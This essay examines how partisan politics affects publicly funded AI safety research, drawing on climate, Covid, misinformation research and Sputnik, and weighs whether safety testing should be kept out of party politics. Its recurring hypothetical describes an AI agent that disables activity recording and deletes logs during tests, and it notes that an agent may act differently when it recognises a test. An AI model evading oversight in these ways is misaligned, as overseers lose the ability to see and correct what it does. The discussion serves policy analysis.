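Britain's main parties have disagreed less. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023. The Labour government that took over in 2024 kept the institute, renamed it the AI Security Institute and later promised it more money. Labour's election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, whereas Sunak had said he would not rush to regulate. Under both governments, though, the institute has relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily.

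British politicians who want stricter rules also come from several parties. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that more than 100 members of Parliament and the House of Lords had joined a campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Supporters included the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne and the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith. The organiser was ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, so the signatures show that concern exists in several parties but not how common it is in each.

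South Korea is a stronger test because its parties are at least as hostile to each other as America's. In December 2024 the National Assembly impeached the conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, for declaring martial law. Twelve days later it passed a general law on AI by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions. The law requires safety measures for very large AI systems and provides a legal basis for a government AI safety institute. It also supports the country's AI industry, which both parties wanted.

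The Korean vote suggests that bitter party politics alone does not make AI safety a partisan issue. Other differences between the two countries could matter more. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, where election law lets their owners and employees spend heavily on campaigns, and the president has personally taken a side. American politicians have also fought mainly over restrictions, such as limits on data centres and on state laws, while the Korean bill combined safety rules with help for industry.

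## What happens to research when parties take sides on its subject?

American parties took sides on climate change, Covid-19 and online misinformation while scientists were studying all three with public money. The effects on research varied. Climate scientists' funding grew over decades as the parties moved apart, but misinformation researchers began dropping projects within months of a congressional investigation. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, competition between politicians brought scientists far more money.

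### How a subject becomes partisan

A question is politicised when it becomes a matter of political dispute, whether or not the dispute follows party lines. It is polarised along party lines when people's views on it can also be predicted from their party. The shift from politicisation to polarisation usually starts with political leaders, who often disagree about the remedy before they disagree about the facts.

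Legislators can cooperate on a new subject before anyone has settled what kind of problem it is. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators and examined four state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. One was an Idaho law on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Its supporters presented it as a matter of governing AI rather than criminal justice, on which the parties already disagreed. The parties found it harder to agree when supporters described a problem as one of inequality or wanted more than disclosure from companies. The study probably overstates how easily the parties agreed, because it left out bills that failed and because only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted replied.

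Once leaders take a position, many of their supporters adopt it. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, were surveying the same Danes repeatedly in 2010 and 2011 when major parties suddenly changed position. The parties proposed first to halve a widely used unemployment insurance programme and later to abolish a popular early retirement scheme. Each time, their supporters moved about 15 percentage points towards the new position, compared with similar people whose party had not moved. Some went from opposing the cuts to supporting them, although the cuts could cost them money. Because the changes were sudden, it is unlikely that the parties were just following their voters.

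Interest groups then join a side. In the climate debate, fossil-fuel companies worked with conservative groups that already opposed regulation. Such an alliance makes a position harder to abandon, since a politician who does so may lose donors as well as voters.

Eventually a belief becomes a sign of which side someone is on, and evidence has less effect on it. Dunlap's *Climate-Change Views* describes Gallup's polling on global warming between 1997 and 2008. The share of Republicans who thought its effects had already begun fell from 47 to 41 percent, even as the share who thought most scientists believed in global warming rose from 39 to 56 percent.

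Expertise does not fully protect people from political polarization. *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople* (Levin, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) found that political ideology predicted beliefs about Covid-19 treatments even among critical care doctors. The differences were linked to the partisan cable news the doctors preferred, not to how much research they had seen.

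### Two experiments on politics and trust

In *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, Flores, Cole and colleagues showed 12,955 people in seven countries the same policies but varied whether they came from liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both or non-partisan experts. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of zero, people rated their own side's policies 1.00 on average and the other side's 0.66. Proposals from experts averaged 0.99 and those from coalitions 0.93, almost as high as those from people's own side.

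The effect was no clearer in the United States than elsewhere. It was largest in Sweden and Italy and close to zero in Britain. It was also modest, at less than half the 0.77 points by which people preferred a policy that emphasised public health to one that emphasised the economy. But participants saw each label only briefly, whereas voters hear from their parties for years. Slothuus and Bisgaard suspect that experiments underestimate parties' influence for reasons like this.

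Scientists can also lose trust by taking sides themselves. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans for the study *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). A random half read about the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect.

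Zhang also offered everyone articles from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37 percent of those who had not heard about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23 percent of those who had. Their trust in American scientists generally fell too, but by much less than their trust in *Nature* (0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations). The endorsement gained *Nature* little trust among Biden supporters and barely changed anyone's opinion of the candidates. The loss of trust was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who had expected one, so a scientific body with a neutral reputation has the most trust to lose.

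### Climate science

In 1997, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to say that global warming had begun. That year governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions, and conservative commentators attacked both the treaty and the science behind it. By 2008 the parties were 35 points apart on whether warming had begun. Congress had divided earlier. Dunlap dates a noticeable gap in environmental votes to the Republican takeover of the House in 1994. In Gallup figures cited by the Breakthrough Institute, the partisan gap in the share of people who worried a great deal about climate change grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

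Research budgets showed a different pattern. The US Global Change Research Program coordinates climate research across 15 federal agencies and departments. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025) gives their reported spending, adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Reported spending, in 2023 dollars |
|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.03 billion |
| 2000 | $2.29 billion |
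| 2010 | $2.67 billion |
| 2020 | $2.68 billion |
| 2021 | $3.65 billion |
| 2023 | $4.25 billion |

Comparing only these years hides a long dip in spending. The Government Accountability Project's *President's FY 2009 climate science budget proposal remains below the 2001 level* puts President Bush's request for 2009 18 percent below the 1995 peak in real terms. Party division may have contributed to the dip. The jump after 2020 is also hard to interpret, because agencies decide which of their work counts. The National Science Foundation's figure alone rose from $267 million to $709 million in one year, so some of the increase may be relabelling. Still, spending was higher in 2020 than in 2000, although the parties were much further apart.

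Climate research has some protection because it is spread across many agencies and overlaps with work that both parties value. In 2026 bipartisan majorities in Congress rescued climate research at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) from cuts President Trump wanted, according to a news report reposted by Saving Seafood (2026). That November, a Senate bill again rejected his plan to abolish NOAA's research office (Gerard, 2026, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*). In *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee justifies NOAA's $6.2 billion by pointing to fisheries and weather forecasting. The Senate's modest increases for other science agencies contrast with the House's plans (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Congress has not yet agreed and has until 11 December to do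 so.

The administration did more damage where it could act without Congress. In April 2025 it cancelled the contract for the staff who coordinated the programme, and it dismissed the researchers writing the next National Climate Assessment, a summary of the evidence which must by law be produced at least every four years. The coordinating office cost $8.1 million in 2020, about 0.3 percent of the cost of the research it coordinated. The administration also kept government scientists out of a planning meeting for the next international climate assessment. A new alliance of American academics began nominating experts instead, so some of the work continued without the government.

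### Public health

Covid-19 did not have to divide people by party. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* describes how Canadian politicians and voters broadly agreed on the response in 2020. In the United States, politicians and voters split by party, and the dispute later reached the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, the scientific journal of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

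In January 2025 the new Trump administration ordered health agencies to pause their public communications, and the CDC's scientific journal missed an issue for the first time in its history. *Trump Administration Attacks on Scientific Integrity* (2025), which reports this, was written by Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations to criticise the administration, but health officials also described interference to reporters. In CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal*, they say that political appointees held back three finished studies of bird flu for weeks while the virus was spreading, including one on infected pet cats whose owners worked in the dairy industry. The appointees instead asked for research on the health effects of wildfires, days after Trump had criticised California's Democratic governor over fires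 there. Staff searched for something suitable and published it, some because they feared for their jobs.

In April 2026 the health department stopped the journal from publishing a study of Covid-19 vaccines. The researchers had compared the odds of a positive test among vaccinated and unvaccinated people who were ill enough to seek hospital care. They concluded that the vaccine had roughly halved emergency visits and hospital stays among otherwise healthy adults that winter. The department objected that earlier infections and differences in who seeks care can distort such results (Stobbe, 2026, *CDC blocks release of study on COVID vaccine effectiveness*). Fiona Havers, a former CDC doctor, replied that the method is designed to deal with such differences in care-seeking, and that earlier infection matters little now that most Americans have had the virus. Leading medical journals have published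 studies that use the same method. The department's objection is scientifically legitimate, but journals usually handle such doubts through review and published criticism. The department prevented other scientists from judging the study for themselves by stopping its publication.

The administration also ended more than 40 research grants related to vaccine hesitancy in March 2025, according to the Senate minority staff. The grants funded research on why people refuse vaccines and how to increase uptake, which would have been useful during a large measles outbreak in Texas that spring.

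### Misinformation research

Misinformation researchers had much less protection. During the 2020 election, a group led by Stanford and the University of Washington alerted social media companies to false claims about voting. The companies labelled, removed or suppressed just over a third of the posts the group reported. Republicans accused the researchers of helping the government to censor conservatives. Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, demanded their correspondence, and conservative groups and state officials went to court.

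*Misinformation research is buckling under GOP legal attacks* (Nix, Zakrzewski and Menn, 2023) reports that Alex Stamos, who founded Stanford's Internet Observatory, told congressional staff that the investigation had cost the university nearly $1 million in legal fees and had discouraged it from doing a similar study in 2024. The article also describes a computer scientist who applied only to private universities, because public ones have to release records on request, and others who considered calling their subject "information integrity" to attract less attention.

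The damage spread to research that had little to do with elections. In 2022 an advisory council at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved a $150 million programme on how to communicate health information, including advice on nutrition and cancer screening. The NIH halted it in 2023. A spokesperson said that both lawsuits and budgets had contributed to the decision. For comparison, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has an annual budget of $10 million.

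The critics also had a serious argument. A federal appeals court found in 2023 that the White House, the FBI and health officials had probably violated the right to free speech by pressing companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court rejected the case in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown they had the right to sue, so it did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. The ruling did not restore the research. The Stanford observatory lost most of its staff that year, which the university attributed to a lack of funding rather than outside pressure. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation said it would no longer support work against misinformation if that work could be used to restrict Americans' lawful speech, and it cancelled grants in the field.

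### When rivalry paid for research

In the United States after Sputnik, by contrast, partisan criticism was followed by more money for research. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, was president when the Soviet Union launched the satellite in 1957, and Democrats controlled Congress. Leading Democrats accused him of letting the Soviet Union get ahead, and Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, held hearings on the country's missile and space programmes. Within a year the government had created NASA and the defence research agency now called DARPA, and Congress had passed a law to spend about $1 billion on education in science, mathematics and foreign languages. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million in 1958 to $134 million in 1959.

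Both parties accepted that Sputnik existed and disagreed about who was doing enough in response. The research did not threaten a major American industry, and aerospace companies and universities gained from it, so powerful groups in both parties wanted more. But rivalry was not a careful way to set priorities. In 1960, John F. Kennedy campaigned on a Soviet missile lead that turned out not to exist. NASA's share of federal spending reached about 4.4 percent in 1966 and fell to about 1 percent by 1975, after Americans had won the race to the Moon.

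Competition with China could raise spending on AI in a similar way, but most of the money would probably go towards building more powerful systems. Safety research would benefit if politicians decided that the United States needed reliable control of its own AI to stay ahead. A visible accident might help safety research more. In Britain, for example, security incidents preceded the promise of another £120 million for the AI Security Institute.

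### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like climate science, AI safety research could produce findings that lead to costly rules for a rich industry. Experts in both fields also ask the public to trust them about dangers that are hard to observe directly, and opponents can portray these experts as activists. The Trump administration already does this in its attacks on effective altruism.

So far, though, the parties differ more on what to do about AI than on whether it is worrying. The Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but they differed widely in their trust in the United States to regulate it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports the same pattern among local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023.

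Partisan opinions on AI could diverge quickly. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally favourably in 2024, but that by May 2026 Democrats had become much more hostile and Republicans more favourable. YouGov's figures on human extinction suggest something similar, since the gap between liberals and conservatives shifted by 20 points in three years. The gap between the parties on climate took 11 years to shift by 36 points. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and one gap is between ideologies while the other is between parties. The groups also moved differently, as Republicans became less likely to believe that warming had begun, whereas conservatives' worry about AI has hardly changed.

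Both parties are also divided internally. Politico's *Poll* (2026) describes Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposing Trump's attempt to override state AI laws, and the White House fighting an AI safety bill from Republicans in Utah. Politicians who disagree with their own leaders give voters mixed cues, which should slow polarisation but may not prevent it. In 2008 Dunlap wondered whether John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate and a supporter of emissions cuts, would bring his party closer to his view on climate, but the gap between the parties continued to widen.

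Unlike companies in most industries facing regulation, some AI companies warn the public about their own products. Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of binding rules. A Republican who distrusts academics might listen to an executive. But the companies are split, and OpenAI's president has funded the other side. Many people also suspect that the warnings are marketing. If voters come to associate safety research with one company and its political allies, the warnings could make the research more partisan.

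Publicly funded AI safety research seems to be organised more like misinformation research than like climate science. It is a small field in which researchers, officials and companies share information in private, as the Stanford group did. The charge of censorship is harder to make against tests of a model's dangerous abilities, because they do not remove anyone's posts, but it would be easier to make against studies of how AI influences political opinions, which the AI Security Institute also carries out. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre costs only slightly more than the office that coordinated American climate research. Congress kept funding climate research after the administration had emptied that office, but if the testing centre were emptied too, little other federal work on AI safety would remain.

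## Should technical safety questions be kept out of party politics?

A hostile administration could end most federal work on AI safety by removing the staff of one small office, so many supporters of the research want to keep it entirely out of party politics. This makes more sense for some questions than for others. What a model did in a test is a matter of fact. The likelihood of a catastrophe depends on facts that nobody fully knows. How much risk is acceptable, and who should bear the burden of reducing it, depend on values as well as evidence.

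### One test result, four questions

Suppose a government institute gives an AI agent 1,000 programming tasks on a computer that records everything the agent does. In 12 tasks the agent turns off the recording and carries on working. In another 18 it deletes part of the record while freeing up disk space, and the testers cannot tell whether it was hiding anything. (All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.)

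The testers can read the records to find out what the model did. The model evaded oversight in 1.2 percent of tasks, or 3 percent if unclear cases count. Because chance affects a sample of this size, the true rate of clear evasion could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 percent. Other laboratories can repeat the test to check the result.

The likelihood of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day and it behaves as it did in the test, it will turn off the recording about 12,000 times a day, and almost all of those cases may be harmless. An analyst would also need to know how often the agent does something dangerous while nobody is watching, and how often people would be unable to stop it. The test provides no evidence on either, and the agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. One competent analyst could put the chance of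 catastrophe this year at 1 in 10,000, and another could read the same records and put it at 1 in 10 million. Better evidence might bring their estimates closer together.

Now suppose they agree that the agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. For 340 million Americans, that is 3,400 deaths on average. A cost-benefit analyst who values each life at $10 million would count this as a $34 billion loss, and might approve the agent if its benefits were larger. Someone who thinks a company has no right to gamble with other people's lives would refuse, and more testing would not change either person's mind.

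Safety engineers have run into this problem too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a release has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite. The rule in British safety regulation that risks must be made "as low as reasonably practicable" helps, but somebody still has to decide how much expense is reasonable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that methods for judging a model's overall risk are underdeveloped, and that it is unclear, for example, whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

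Finally, suppose closer monitoring would make the agent much safer but cost $200 million a year. The company, its customers or taxpayers could pay. Under a ban, everyone who would have benefited from the agent would lose out instead. Economists can estimate how much each group would lose under each policy, but they cannot determine from those estimates who should bear the losses.

Regulators have traditionally asked experts how large a risk is and then negotiated whether and how to reduce it, according to *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), a dissertation by the philosopher Heather Douglas. For AI, this would mean that experts interpret test results and estimate the likelihood of catastrophe, while politicians decide how much risk is acceptable and who pays.

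### The case for keeping them out

The agent in the example turned off the recording 12 times, and that count is the same whichever party is in office. A minister who dislikes the result can ask for another test or argue that the risk is worth taking, but winning an election does not make anyone better at reading the records. In *Depoliticisation, Good and Bad*, the political theorist Ugur Aytac warns that when collecting scientific evidence becomes part of a political contest, passions and group feelings can make people less responsive to the evidence.

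Politicians also have a conflict of interest. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that good public deliberation requires some depoliticisation, because electoral interests cause problems even when politicians care about the whole community. A government that has promised voters an AI boom will want reassuring safety test results, and its opponents may want alarming ones.

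One hostile party can also end a programme that the other party supports, as happened to misinformation research. Governments' interest in AI safety has already proved unstable. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone contrasts Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit with the "AI Action Summit" in the same series, held in Paris in early 2025. There, US Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone lists changes of government and competition over AI among the possible reasons for the shift, so party politics may explain only part of it.

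Research often takes longer than a government lasts. An American doctorate commonly takes longer than a four-year presidential term. Testers can detect a trend only by repeating comparable tests. If each new government chose its own tests, nobody could tell whether models had become more likely to evade oversight.

Public trust in safety testers matters most in an emergency. If an institute's testers found a model so dangerous that it had to be switched off at once, the government would need supporters of both parties to believe them. If half the country already regarded the institute as a campaign group, it would have little time to persuade them.

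### Practical proposals

People who want to avoid a partisan fight recommend plain language about shared values, annual briefings for both parties, and early access to findings for journalists of different political leanings. These measures are inexpensive and unlikely to do harm, but they only help if politicians have no strong reason to start a fight. Climate change became a partisan issue in the United States even though scientists had many chances to brief Republicans.

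A more ambitious proposal is a confidential database in which AI companies would report accidents and near misses. The model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the American aviation regulator. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI, because there are so few leading companies that readers might guess which one had the accident. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to check what the experts say, and private exchanges between companies, researchers and officials made misinformation research easy to attack. California already requires developers to report critical incidents to the state, as the German Marshall Fund notes, so a confidential database would be most useful for near misses that the law does not cover.

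Another suggestion is for AI safety researchers to stay on neutral terms with AI ethics, which many Americans associate with the left. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) warn that the perceived conflict between the fields affects how much people working on AI trust each other and collaborate, and that it is easy to slip into thinking of "us" and "them". Researchers can avoid joining the other field's campaigns without disowning its findings. Tests for discrimination and sabotage may need much of the same software and statistics, so separating the fields for appearances' sake would waste expertise.

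Supporters of these proposals often point to the ozone layer, which governments agreed to protect in 1987 without a lasting partisan split. Dotson (2022) argues in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* that the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals depended on the availability of substitutes. Some companies had already begun phasing out the chemicals under public pressure, and Greenpeace hired engineers to develop a safer refrigerant. AI is a harder case because no one has yet found a substitute that offers everything people want from advanced AI without the danger. Successful alignment research might produce one, which is a reason to fund it early, before stricter rules become expensive for the industry.

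### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers have criticized the strict separation of facts from values since the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they considered that sure enough.

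Simple decision theory leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that holding back a safe model costs *F* and releasing a dangerous one costs *M*. To minimise the expected loss, a regulator should hold the model back when the chance that it is dangerous is greater than

F / (F + M)

If a needless delay costs $1 billion and a dangerous release costs $99 billion, delaying a model has the lower expected cost when the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 percent. If a dangerous release costs only $9 billion, that threshold rises to 10 percent. Two regulators who agree that a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous would therefore make opposite decisions if one put the harm at $99 billion and the other at $9 billion.

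*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) extends Rudner's argument to the stages of research before a hypothesis is accepted. It describes how scientists can make consequential errors when they choose a method, record data or interpret results. For a given test, a looser standard for statistical significance produces more false alarms, and a stricter one misses more real effects. Only a better test or more data can reduce both kinds of error.

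Douglas's main example concerns dioxin, a toxic pollutant. For a study completed in 1978, scientists gave rats one of three doses of it, or none, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Douglas reports in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that an industry-sponsored review of the slides helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Counting too few tumours could lead to weak rules and more illness, while counting too many could lead to needless regulation.

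The AI testers face the same problem with the 18 unclear cases. They may hold back a safe product if they count these cases as evasion, or miss a warning if they leave them out. Institutions outside science already set their standards by the consequences of error. As Douglas notes, an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas a court accepts letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones.

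The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this objection in the 1953 paper, arguing that a scientist who says the probability is 5 percent has already accepted the hypothesis that 5 percent is correct. Douglas adds that scientists often cannot estimate how errors at an early stage affect the final result. For example, researchers who study causes of death often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable.

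Other philosophers are unconvinced. Isaac Levi distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and thought that only deciding how to act required ethical values. In *Epistemic Virtues*, John Norton denies that Rudner's paper establishes its conclusion. Katie Steele's *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends a version of it for scientists who advise governments. This version fits AI testing well, because a regulator may need to know whether a model passed or failed, and setting a pass mark requires deciding which mistakes are worse.

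The testers can still avoid many hidden judgements. They can report the 12 clear cases separately from the 18 unclear ones, explain how they classified them, and publish the records where it is safe. They can also set their definitions before the test, when nobody knows which company or party the result will help.

Douglas's argument does not allow politicians to choose the facts either. In her account, values help to determine how much evidence people should require, but they are not evidence themselves. A minister may say that 12 evasions in 1,000 tasks are too few to justify a ban, but may not deny that the evasions happened on the grounds that a ban would be expensive. Value judgements also need not follow party lines, since most supporters of both American parties want AI to stay under human control. The argument rules out value-free testing, but it is compatible with testing that does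 not change with the party in power.

### What depoliticisation can hide

Taking a question out of politics can let people avoid an argument they need to have. In *What is Wrong with Politicisation?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna imagines a society that practises slavery and does not regard it as a matter for political debate. Politicising slavery there would clearly be an improvement. McKenna also describes a republican view of politics (unrelated to the American party), in which people must be able to contest the power that others have over them. An expert panel that accepted a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction would have a great deal of power over everyone else.

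Such a panel might not share the public's values. *Democratising Risk* (Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp, 2021) calls for deliberative democratic processes and a wider range of approaches in the study of existential risk. A later version objects that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of vast future value, and that its ethical assumptions do not represent most people's. By that definition, a world where people lived comfortably but never developed advanced technology might count as a catastrophe. Many voters would disagree, so even an estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe can involve a political choice about what counts as one.

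If elected politicians refuse to say how much risk from AI is acceptable, the company releasing the model makes that decision instead. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments have neglected established safety thresholds and implicitly accepted arbitrary ones set by people with an interest in deploying AI.

Governments may also find it convenient to hand difficult decisions to experts. The political scientist Matthew Wood studies depoliticisation partly as a way for governments to avoid blame, for example for slow economic growth. A minister who says that "the experts approved it" can take credit for the benefits of AI and blame a committee for an accident. Whoever appoints the committee also gains influence that voters do not easily notice. If experts decide how much risk is acceptable, parties have a strong reason to fight over which experts are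 chosen.

Aytac proposes that depoliticisation is bad when it both arbitrarily treats one part of life as non-political, despite its close resemblance to things people accept as political, and has supposed benefits too weak to justify it. Depoliticising the choice of an acceptable AI risk seems to meet both conditions. Legislatures vote on speed limits, which also trade lives against convenience, and experts have no special knowledge of how many lives convenience is worth. Depoliticising the reading of an agent's records does not meet the conditions, because reading them involves little power over anyone and politicians would probably do it worse.

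If AI might kill voters, they are entitled to choose between parties that would respond to that risk differently. Elections are a crude way to choose, since each party offers one package covering AI, taxes and everything else. But if both parties let an agency decide how much risk is acceptable, people who wanted to halt AI development or speed it up would have nobody to vote for.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the AI safety field excluded ordinary people by design, preferring long technical posts and private meetings with policymakers. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds a related fault in three different manifestos: MIRI's on existential risk, Marc Andreessen's in favour of faster technological progress, and one by critics of present-day AI. All three describe AI's effects as largely predetermined, which leaves the public with less to decide. The 2025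 article recommends relying on observable evidence and letting a wide range of people deliberate on what AI should do for them.

### Both parties or one?

People also disagree about tactics. Someone could believe that how much risk is acceptable is a proper subject for elections and still think it unwise to make safety the cause of one party. Others would prefer to avoid party politics but think they need a party to get anything done.

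Advocates of neutrality worry mainly about credibility. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035, and who keeps posting about zoning reform between television appearances. People would start to doubt that the asteroid was real. Max Winga, an AI safety advocate, thinks experts who step into partisan politics get punished for it, citing the Pentagon's attack on Anthropic as "woke". Some advocates also regret relying on President Biden's executive order, which needed no Republican votes and, they believe, gave Republicans a reason to turn against an issue on which most had no firm view. They would rather support only bills with sponsors from both parties.

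Technical safety questions can still be kept out of party politics in many places. The German Marshall Fund counted nine state bills on transparency for AI developers. Democrats proposed four, Republicans proposed four, and members of both parties sponsored one. NOTUS found that members of Congress are more divided.

Neutrality has drawbacks, however. *Politics is an EA blindspot* argues that effective altruists' non-partisan habits in public discussion and funding do more harm than people realise, because research that depends on understanding the political situation does not get done. A cause that offends nobody is also easy to ignore. A party can provide campaign workers, money and officials who care about the subject. When it loses power, its supporters can continue the work through charities and state governments, as American environmentalists have done.

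Some people want the left to take up AI safety. In a reply to *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, one reader argues that safety advocates avoided the left, joined the leading AI companies and ended up helping them to race. The reader thinks working with the left would have made them warier of commercial motives. An opinion article on the progressive website Common Dreams urges Democrats to offer stronger AI safeguards as an alternative to Republican policy. The party had room to do so. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) observed in August, less than three months before the midterm elections, that the party had not yet set out its vision for AI.

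Cooperation can end quickly once a politician proposes a costly restriction. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes how New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, and President Trump briefly sounded alike on AI, until Hochul ordered a moratorium. A White House official then accused Democrats of wanting to "stifle innovation" and weaken America against China. But not all conservatives opposed restrictions. The same article describes activists with ties to the Tea Party, a conservative movement, protesting against data centres and telling Republicans to stop ignoring the issue.

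Seth Herd would compete within both parties instead of choosing one. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that most general election candidates will say they are cautious about AI, so voters who want someone sincere must find and support one in a primary. Commenters replied that few voters choose a candidate because of AI, and that every small interest group believes its own cause is the most important. Herd accepted that AI mattered little to most voters so far, but expected opinion to change quickly if AI caused obvious harm, as public opinion had just before the Covid-19 lockdowns.

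The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that policy usually changes in small steps while a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups controls a subject, but can change suddenly and by a lot once the subject becomes part of a wider political conflict. People who mainly want steady research funding should therefore prefer the small circle. People who think only a halt to AI development can prevent disaster probably cannot get one that way, so a public fight may be worth the risk to them.

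Whether bipartisan or partisan funding supports more research depends largely on how quickly a programme can recover after a hostile government. Suppose that both parties would support a programme at $20 million a year, or $160 million over eight years. One party alone would spend $100 million a year but holds power for only four of those years, and the other would spend nothing, so the partisan programme gets $400 million. If it needs the first two years of funding to rehire staff and restart projects, only about $200 million pays for productive research. If it needs three, only $100 million does, which is less than the bipartisan programme's $160 million. Partisan funding is therefore better suited to buying computers or running short projects than to training scientists.

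Congress has to act again to repeal a law, so one party could pass lasting rules during a brief period of control, though it would usually need some votes from the other party in the Senate.

### Advocates and honest brokers

The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, does not ask scientists to stay out of politics. He describes four roles that they can legitimately play, and a fifth that he warns against. Applied to the agent that turned off the recording, they look like this:

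| Role | What the expert does with the test result |
|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes the result and offers no advice |
| Science arbiter | Answers officials' factual questions, such as whether the previous model did the same |
| Issue advocate | Argues openly for one policy, such as banning the agent |
| Honest broker | Sets out the options, from release with closer monitoring to a ban, and the likely effects of each |
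| Stealth issue advocate | Wants a ban and claims that the science requires it |

Pielke compares honest brokers to travel websites, which tell people where they could go and let them choose. He considers open advocacy healthy in a democracy, but wrote in a 2007 book chapter that it threatens to crowd out honest brokers. Stealth advocacy does the most damage, because it gives opponents of the policy a reason to attack the science. If a researcher says "this test proves we must stop," people who disagree only about stopping have a reason to dispute the test.

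Pielke notes that an expert's best role is very different when a tornado is approaching than when a country is setting its abortion policy. Almost everyone wants to survive a tornado, so good information is nearly enough to decide what to do. Many people worried about extinction see AI the same way, but politicians who agree that AI could be dangerous still disagree about how much growth or military advantage to give up. A safety expert who ignores that disagreement can easily become a stealth advocate.

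One person can rarely act as an honest broker, because everyone has biases and nobody knows all the relevant facts. Pielke therefore prefers committees with real authority and good connections to policymakers. Even these can fail. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, he accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, of stealth advocacy. A committee on AI would also have to decide which options were realistic enough to list, and either including or leaving out a permanent ban would be a political act.

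Complete independence from politics may not be desirable either. *The science of AI is too important to be left to the scientists* argues that "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance" on global issues. For example, government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which gives politicians some influence over the wording but also makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later.

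Dotson is more sceptical of neutral experts and prefers what the political scientist Charles Lindblom called "thoughtful partisans". These are analysts who admit that their work serves particular interests and values, do not distort the data, and look for solutions that opponents can accept. Dotson's main example is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute. Companies in the state pay fees for using toxic chemicals, and the institute's scientists help them find affordable replacements without first settling how dangerous each chemical is. In AI, a thoughtful partisan might develop monitoring that is cheap enough for companies to adopt even if their executives think extinction is very unlikely. Dotson admits that this approach tends to produce gradual change, which would do little to reassure anyone who expects a catastrophe within a few years.

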